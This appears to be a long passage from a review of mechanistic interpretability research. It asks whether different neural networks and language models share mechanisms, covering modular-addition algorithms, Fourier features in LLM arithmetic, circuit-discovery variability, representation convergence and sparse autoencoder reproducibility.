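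However, as they acknowledge, the network never computes this total. Its output weights can be positive or negative, so a dependence in the neurons' activity can shrink or cancel before it reaches the logits. Distance irrelevance is calculated directly from the logits. Subtracting the square of a model's score from 1 gives the largest share of the variance that a - b can explain. This is 97% for Model A, which scores 0.17, and 28% for Model B, which scores 0.85. So Model B's correct logits may depend partly on a - b, but most of their variation has another source.

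By the working criterion, the two models do not share a mechanism, although they have much in common. Pizza predicts blind spots that Model B doesn't have. If Clock means that the angles are added before the MLP layer, it predicts the wrong geometry for Model B's first-layer neurons, which lie almost entirely in a disc. Model A has a description that passes every test so far, but Model B still lacks one.

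### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect interchange score does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that do so perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found about 536 consistent interpretations per part on average, or 45,543 in total. They also tried the reverse, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looking for each in the network. Both achieved perfect interchange scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

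As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

XOR is an extreme case, however, because its four possible inputs allow only 16 combinations of a source run and a run to alter. Addition modulo 59 allows over 12 million, so there are many more tests that a wrong explanation could fail. Training one network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This fits the idea that a model with many tasks has less freedom in how it performs each one.

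But larger networks can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

If a single network has thousands of valid explanations, two teams can describe it differently without either making a mistake. So different published accounts of two networks don't prove that the networks differ. Two networks could also share an explanation by chance, because each has so many. The working criterion is vulnerable to this, so a description should have to predict the results of interventions that researchers didn't use to find it.

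### Many circuits in the same language model

Méloux and colleagues left open whether the problem extends to language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, which tested copying, the model received five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and had to produce the target.

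The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they are in the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They then extracted circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a scrambled prompt hardly changes the output. Using three fresh samples of prompts for each condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the mismatch appeared even when the only change was a new sample of prompts.

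The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the core common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band they came from. In interchange interventions on all but the smallest model, swapping internal states between bands succeeded at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as swapping them within a band.

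The extracted circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which makes a special mechanism for rare words unlikely.

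Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized answer. In six of them, separate experiments confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule.

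How strictly a circuit is evaluated can also determine whether it looks nearly complete or nearly useless. A strict evaluation keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. A looser and more common one also keeps every other outgoing connection of the components involved. For the same core, accuracy across the five models ranged from 12% to 62% under the strict evaluation and from 51% to 99% under the looser one.

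All these comparisons were between circuits within one model. They show how much apparent diversity a discovery method can produce when the network stays the same, but they do not show that different Pythia models share a mechanism.

### Separating diversity from noise

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reduce this noise. It runs a discovery method many times, each time on a random part of the examples. It keeps a component if nearly all the runs include it, excludes it if nearly all leave it out, and otherwise makes no decision. If each run drops 90% of the examples at random and a decision needs more than 95% agreement, the decision will hold, with high statistical confidence, after any five additions, deletions or replacements in the original set of examples. On language tasks in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections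 and were at least as accurate.

But a stable circuit may not be the only valid one. A method consistently biased toward one of several equivalent pathways would select that pathway every time. The guarantee also covers only one network and one discovery method, so it does not show that another network has the same circuit.

Measured diversity between networks combines real differences with variation that the circuit extraction method produces even on a single network. To separate the two, researchers need to repeat the extraction on each network and check whether circuits from different networks differ more than repeated extractions from the same network do. They also need to test whether any remaining difference changes how the networks respond to interventions.

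The evidence for Clock and Pizza is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because it comes from formulas for the logits and tests on every pair of inputs, not from an automated search for a circuit. Comparisons between language models are more vulnerable. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, such studies have often judged similarity mainly by how much the circuits overlap.

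## How language models add numbers

Addition is the one task for which researchers can look directly for the toy networks' mechanism in language models. The tasks differ somewhat, because ordinary sums don't wrap around as the toy networks' sums do, and language models learn addition from text along with everything else. But the number embeddings of language models also contain circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle's period is the number of steps in one full turn, so a circle with period 10 puts all numbers with the same last digit at the same point. The question is whether language models also add numbers by adding angles.

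### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of the held-out questions correctly. They then measured how much each attention and MLP layer added to the logit of every candidate answer, and broke these contributions into waves.

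Slow waves raised the logits of all numbers near the correct answer. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the logits of all numbers with the correct remainder. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 favors even numbers and a wave with period 10 favors numbers that end in 8. Adding the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108.

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow ones (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from the layers' outputs.

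| Waves removed | Accuracy: attention only | Accuracy: MLP layers only | Accuracy: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right, and without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. So in this model the MLP layers mostly estimate the size of the answer, and attention is mainly responsible for remainders, though the MLP layers also contribute to them.

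The waves came from pretraining, the initial training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the addition questions alone, it reached 94.44% accuracy, showed no fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 53.95%, but it reached 100% with all five seeds when its number embeddings were copied from a pretrained model and held fixed. The architecture and task were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from pretraining. These results and Fu and colleagues' controlled experiments on number embeddings support the view that a network trained on one artificial task is a poor guide to a language model.

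Fine-tuning could have created some of the mechanism in GPT-2-XL, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Phi-2, which they only prompted with examples. Both had similar waves, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All the errors from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals are not public, were multiples of 10, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models use the same features. The error pattern alone is weak evidence for that, because failing to carry the one also gives an answer that is wrong by 10.

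### The helix in GPT-J

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the most detailed case that language models use Clock. It tested three models, without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

In their account, these models represent each number *a* as a point on a generalized helix. An ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, combines a circle with a straight line. This one combines a line, which represents the number's size, with four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The point's position depends on nine functions of *a*: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each period.

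Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal state at that number with the point on the helix for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's actual state for the right number. A nine-dimensional summary from principal component analysis raised the logit by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no comparable effect. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including division by 5, so number representations probably contain more than the helix describes.

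According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds the numbers in four steps.

1. It represents a and b as helices, each at its own position in the prompt.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of the twenty carried the helices for a and b, five passed the helix for a + b to the logits, and the other four did some of both. Across MLP layers 14 to 18, the output fitted the helix for a + b increasingly well and acted mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of the MLP output went directly to the logits.

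The account also extends to individual neurons. Using about 1% of its neurons, GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts it had originally got right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If forgotten carries caused these errors, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last step. The logits have a strong period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also get high logits.

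### Does the helix separate Clock from Pizza?

Kantamneni and Tegmark consider creating the helix for a + b the central step of the Clock algorithm, and they take the helix's presence as compelling evidence that all three models use Clock. But the Pizza algorithm also produces a circle for a + b, although its signal weakens as the inputs move apart.

A circle fitted to a + b would match a perfect Pizza quite well, just as the Clock formula explains about 80% of the variance in a perfect Pizza's logits. A good fit shows that the model has represented the sum, but doesn't show how the model computed it.

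The neuron fits don't show which algorithm GPT-J uses either. They include waves in a, b and a + b, but none in a - b. The early neurons mostly follow waves in a and b, as the first MLP layer does in Pizza networks, and the later ones follow waves in a + b, which both algorithms produce. The fits give each neuron separate phases for a and b, so they could be used to check whether the phases are equal, which produces a disc, or independent, which produces a torus. Testing whether the strength of the a + b signal depends on a - b would be more direct.

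Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities in Clock's second step, but they could not isolate that computation. They mention Pizza as a sign of how many solutions even a one-layer transformer has, and allow that Clock may be only one of several methods working together. Their evidence supports Clock in the loose sense that a model combines circular representations of two numbers into a circular representation of their sum. Whether these models use Clock in the narrower sense that Zhong and colleagues gave the term is still open.

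The three models may also differ from one another. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two, although Llama also represents the input numbers as helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, and suggest that its gated MLP layers are the reason. Each neuron in a gated layer passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Clock needs multiplication, which an ordinary MLP layer lacks, so one might have expected gating to make Clock easier to learn.

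### A bag of heuristics

In a rival account, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single robust algorithm or just remembering the answers. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, again without fine-tuning.

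A circuit in Llama3-8B preserved 96% of the correct answers' normalized logits, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. One neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. No such neuron can solve 226 - 68 alone, but several together can give 158 the highest logit. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern.

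Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The drop was partial because each answer depends on several rules and the neurons do not always respond when their rule applies.

The account offers a plausible explanation of the model's mistakes. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer less total support. The difference in support was small, and some of it would be expected with any wrong answer. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge a possible bias in the rules, because researchers found them by looking for patterns that people can recognize.

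### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, seems to add by combining the methods described in these accounts. The evidence comes from a replacement network that imitates the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret. For 36 + 59, these features form two main paths.

- The approximate path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
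- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at a sum that ends in 5.

Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the approximate path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6. The replacement network also has an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, so this account may miss some of the mechanism.

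The step that combines the two last digits works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature that reads the two numbers separately cannot, for example, detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. Before its nonlinearity, such a feature can only add a function of the first number to a function of the second. Suppose it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the total input over the two pairs stays the same, so the feature must also respond to at least one of these wrong sums. Similarly, a network of simple neurons cannot produce Clock's angle sum in its first MLP layer.

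Claude also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside explicit arithmetic, for example in citations, where the year a journal was founded and the volume number determine the year of publication. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### Where the accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so the choice of models alone does not explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. Many of their findings are compatible. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 and responds only near the wave's peak acts as a rule about last digits. A slow wave can serve as a rule about ranges. For instance, a wave with a period of 100 and a peak at 165 exceeds 0.58 from 150 to 180. It also exceeds 0.58 from 50 to 80, but the helix's linear component can separate the two ranges.

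All the accounts also describe separate mechanisms for the sum's approximate size and for its last digit or remainder. In GPT-2-XL these are slow and fast waves, in Claude 3.5 Haiku they are approximate and last-digit paths, and in Nikankin and colleagues' account they are range and remainder rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

The accounts disagree about how much of the mechanism the waves explain. Fitted waves preserved only about three-quarters of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons, and some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for answers that begin with 95, have no simple description as waves. We also do not know how systematic the computation is. A network that adds angles should handle all pairs of numbers in the same way, whereas a collection of rules can fail on particular pairs. GPT-J's accuracy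 of 80.5% is compatible with either, since noise could cause errors even in a systematic method.

The models' circuits also differ. In GPT-2-XL, the fast waves depend mostly on attention, whereas in GPT-J and Llama3-8B, attention mainly copies information and the MLP layers do most of the computing. GPT-2-XL's fine-tuning or the different measurement methods might explain this. If neither does, these models share periodic features but use different components to compute with them.

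These findings may not apply to longer numbers. The studies of GPT-J and the Llama models used only numbers that fit in a single token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit separately, must need further steps to combine the digits. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarizes two relevant results. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read three-digit numbers as single tokens. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a boundary between digits. GPT-J's errors of 10, by contrast, did not seem to involve carrying.

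### Number embeddings across model families

Different models are more likely to share a mechanism if they start from similar representations of numbers. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families.

Their first measure was representational similarity analysis. They calculated how similar the embeddings of every pair of numbers were within one model, then checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order in another model. The score is a correlation, so 1 means identical rankings. Numbers consistently scored higher than a random sample of 1,000 other tokens the models shared. Agreement was high within and between model families, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less closely.

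Štefánik and colleagues also compared the strongest frequencies in each model's number embeddings. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Agreement that extensive is still notable. However, the measure doesn't take into account how the frequencies rank among the 63, so the same frequency could have quite different strengths in two models.

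This is good evidence of shared features but weak evidence about algorithms. The embeddings are the input to the computation, and a model could use the same circles for Clock, Pizza or a collection of rules. Part of the agreement also comes from the training text, since Fu and colleagues found the main peaks even in the counts of how often each number occurs.

Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes (small classifiers that read information from a network's internal states) to recover a number from its waves in layers beyond the embeddings. In three models, probes trained on all layers but one were 95% to 100% accurate on the missing layer when it was not near the start or end of the model. Pushing internal states toward the wave pattern of the correct answer corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division, so the models can use these waves to produce answers.

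They also found that probes trained on numbers in ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. A mechanism that researchers find with bare prompts like "a + b =" may therefore look different when the same model adds numbers in a recipe or a medical record.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Engels and colleagues found that language models also place months and weekdays on circles. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on all but one month or weekday, then tested them on the one left out. In six models, the probes recovered every month except January and every weekday except Monday, the first item in each list. The team attributes these misses to a blind spot in the probe at zero.

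*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model does not turn the calendar circle by 180 degrees, as Clock would, even though these circles would be ideal for Clock.

They first located the addition with interchange interventions. Just before the MLP at layer 18, they could replace the month or the number of months to add and get the expected answer with over 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, the accuracy of replacing the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but they could now replace the answer itself. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. At the last position, where the addition happens, a circle of months did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the model had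 already combined its inputs.

The best evidence comes from swaps between different kinds of task. Copying the state from 6 + 8 into any question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. In the other direction, copying the state from "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14. It sometimes answered 114 instead, perhaps because it does not represent the hundreds when it works with dates. Counting answers like 114 as correct, the swap gave the predicted number in over 60% of trials and never produced a month. A calendar circle could not explain this result, because it would place 3 and 15 at the same point, March, yet the swaps gave different numbers for them.

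The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total to a month. It answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the number of months to add was 12 or less, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. Passing December requires an extra conversion if the model adds ordinary numbers, but is no harder than any other step if it rotates around a circle. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as for twenty months after October, swapping its internal state into an addition problem produced the correct total (30 in this case) in 63% of trials, so the addition had often worked and the conversion to a month had failed.

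Feucht and colleagues found that the sums depend on waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which are the periods of decimal arithmetic rather than of the calendar. Using probes trained only on addition, they could change the total in questions about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that these features don't fully control the answer.

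This result is important for the debate over Clock and Pizza because it shows that a model can have a feature without using the algorithm we would naturally infer from it. Llama-3.1-8B has a clear circle of months that it could use to add months, but it uses other features instead. Feucht and colleagues examined only this model, and if we found the same circle in a second one, we still wouldn't know how that model adds months.

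One reason to expect less diversity in language models than in toy networks is that the same mechanism has to serve many tasks, and their work also supports this. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons at layer 18, perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, with a separate group for each period.

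## What recurs across seeds and families of language models

The studies of addition covered only a few language models, usually one copy of each. Other researchers have compared models directly, sometimes using copies that differ only in their seed. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers were looking for different things: a feature, a component's role, its position or a whole algorithm.

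### Five kinds of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott lists five ways a part of one model can correspond to a part of another.

- Functional: the parts do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they appear at the same point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other parts in the same way.
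- Configurational: they have the same geometry in the weights or activations. The dispute over discs and tori in modular addition is about this kind.

Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and treats the others as additional evidence.

Trott tests developmental and positional correspondence on a very simple component, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The test used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each, all trained on the same data. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much each head attended to the previous token in ten English stories.

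The heads appeared at almost the same time in every model, around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Relative depth also varied considerably between model sizes.

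The agreement in timing is convincing, but it covers only one model family and one data set. Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns alone, without testing what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show that the heads serve the same function in different models.

### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit involves induction heads. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the name "Ada". An induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Ada" and raises the logit of "Lovelace". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at the position of "Lovelace" that the token before it was "Ada". This is a simple form of in-context learning, the ability to use new information from the prompt without changing the weights.

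*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked the formation of induction heads to an abrupt change in what models could predict. The change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training settings, and it happened in the same way in some small models trained on a different data set. The result with different data is especially useful because most comparisons between seeds and sizes keep the data fixed.

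Trott argues that induction heads meet four of the five criteria. They appear in models of various sizes, develop in similar ways, depend on previous-token heads and tend to form at similar relative depths.

Later research looked at why induction heads form so regularly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the abrupt change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training explores only 19 dimensions of weight space, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head appears grows roughly with the square of the context length.

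If this rule also holds for full-size models, some of the agreement in timing comes from shared training settings, and models with different context lengths should form the same heads at different times. Researchers still disagree about how much in-context learning depends on induction heads, so a circuit that recurs reliably may still explain less than people first thought.

Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. According to Trott, the circuits developed in fairly similar ways in models of different sizes. This is evidence that recurrence extends beyond induction heads, though still within one family of models.

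### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader kind of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. To test this, they gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbors in each model and counted how many the two models had in common. Stronger language models shared more neighbors with the vision models.

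Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can inflate such comparisons in two ways. First, some similarity scores increase with width even for unrelated models. If two models each represented each of the 1,024 items by 4,096 independent random numbers, they would share only about 1% of their nearest neighbors. Yet their linear CKA, a common similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, would be about 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,024) = 0.8. Real activations are less random, so the inflation is smaller. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

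To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of captions and images, repeated the whole calculation and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

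*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbors are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This agreement also generally rose with capacity after calibration. Agreement on both links and neighbors weakened when the distances also had to be similar. So whether a measure depends on exact distances seems to matter more than whether it is local or global.

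Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether even shared neighbors are much evidence that models are similar. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbor may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of common neighbors between a language model and a vision model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The models still agreed on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

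All these objections concern agreement between text and images. Koepke and colleagues also compared language models with one another and found much stronger agreement. They gave six models descriptions of photographs and, within each category of object, compared how the models ranked the distances between descriptions. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across families.

The agreement among the six models is some of the best evidence that different language models represent inputs similarly. Part of it may come from the wording, since all six models read the same descriptions, and descriptions that share many words are likely to be close in any model. As with number embeddings, we can learn little from it about algorithms.

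### Two algorithms for tracking state

The closest counterpart to Clock and Pizza in language models comes from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after each permutation in a sequence of up to 100. Some models were pretrained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

The models consistently learned one of two algorithms. The associative algorithm combines neighboring permutations, then combines the results, so each step doubles the number of permutations that each result covers. Eight permutations take three steps and 100 take seven. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the overall permutation is odd or even, which is the sign representation that Chughtai and colleagues found in smaller networks. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining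 permutations in a similar way, step by step.

Li, Guo and Andreas identified the algorithms by replacing internal states and by training probes, and the two methods always agreed. They caution that these tests are necessary but not sufficient, so a model's exact mechanism may be more complicated.

Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned, but the order of the training data was sometimes enough to determine it. GPT-2 models divided roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not.

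Models with the associative algorithm also generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. The other models could still get the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full order right. The algorithms count as different mechanisms under the working criterion used for Clock and Pizza because they predict different failures.

This makes it harder to dismiss Clock and Pizza as a peculiarity of one-layer networks or of removing attention. However, composing permutations is as artificial and symmetric as modular addition, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary text also allows more than one algorithm. The result also doesn't settle whether pretraining reduces diversity, because pretraining pushed Pythia toward one algorithm but left GPT-2 split between algorithms.

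Earlier training could also determine which algorithm a model learned. When Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict only the parity, even pretrained Pythia models switched to the parity-associative algorithm. Models first trained on artificial documents made up of permutations, in which some permutations tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm.

### Several circuits for one task

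A single model may also use several mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first showed that a standard method can easily hide this. They extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and another for entity binding, which involves recalling which object is in which box. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other task, using a scale where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The addition circuit scored -0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

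They then extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test while combining two mechanisms.

Next they created variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a Qwen circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

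The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, it may just contain more of a mechanism that both variants use. Rai and colleagues also set their threshold for failure by resampling the test examples, which does not account for the variation between repeated circuit extractions that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia.

On one task, completing a repeated sequence, the circuits worked both ways in all nine comparisons, three in each model. This is the standard task for studying induction heads, so the circuit found most consistently across models also seems to vary least within them.

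These results complicate comparisons between models, because two teams may find different circuits even in identical models if one studies the first object in a list and the other studies the eighth.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to search for features in large models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature. An encoder determines which directions are active, and a decoder adds them up.

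Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions were similar enough. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where they were larger, with about 131,000 features each.

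Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted fairly well where it would be active. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. It was higher with an older autoencoder design, and earlier studies that used that design with fewer features had found more than 90% agreement.

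These results show that the method for finding features is unreliable. They are not evidence that two language models differ, because the language model was the same throughout. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. As with circuits, comparing models therefore requires a baseline from repeated runs on a single model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

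The opposite error is also possible, because autoencoders that start from the same weights can look alike partly for that reason. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders, had used the same seed throughout. They think this probably explains another team's success in matching features between layers.

### Whether features match after a rotation

Two models with the same features may represent them in different directions. A transformer's layers pass information along a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating the space these numbers define and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's answers unchanged. Chance can therefore determine the orientation, as it determines which frequencies a small network uses for modular addition.

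McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that a rotation of the activations accounts for most of the difference between seeds. The main experiment used nine seeds of Pythia-70M. An autoencoder trained on one seed failed on the others, and in the later layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. McCann used a single batch of text to fit a rotation for each pair of models at each layer. After the rotation, the reconstructions explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

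This shows that researchers should align models before comparing directions. But good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features match, because an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well without detecting the same features in them. In a small two-layer model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94% to 98%.

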